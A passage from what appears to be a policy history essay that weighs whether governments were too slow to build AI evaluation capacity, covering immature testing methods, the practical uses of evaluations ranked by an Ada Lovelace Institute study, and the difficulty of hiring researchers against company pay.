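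The case that the methods were too immature rests partly on official testers' accounts of their own work. After a year of hiring and with far better access than a customer's, the institute wrote that its results gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". A regulator could not have blocked a product on weaker evidence from 2023. The problem remained in 2026, when *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, described the study of how AI might cause catastrophe as still in its early stages and argued that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Early results could also have given false comfort. A minister who read in June 2023 that GPT-4 knew less biology than an expert might have decided the matter could wait.

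The strength of each case depends on what a government wanted to do with the results. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute based on interviews with 16 experts, ranks three possible uses from most to least practical: gathering evidence to set priorities, investigating a particular model or company, and licensing, or deciding whether a model may go on sale. If licensing was the least practical use in 2024, the methods of early 2023 were certainly not ready for it. But they were good enough to gather evidence, and a department could have tested chatbots on its own questions before settling the rules for licensing.

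The charge of neglect is most convincing on staffing. Whittlestone and Clark had argued in 2021 that even small measurement projects would train people inside government to understand the technology. Two years later, the taskforce found recruiting leading researchers its hardest problem, because it could not match the companies' pay. Pay in the field had risen steeply in the years before, so a government that had started hiring in 2021 would have faced less competition for the same people.
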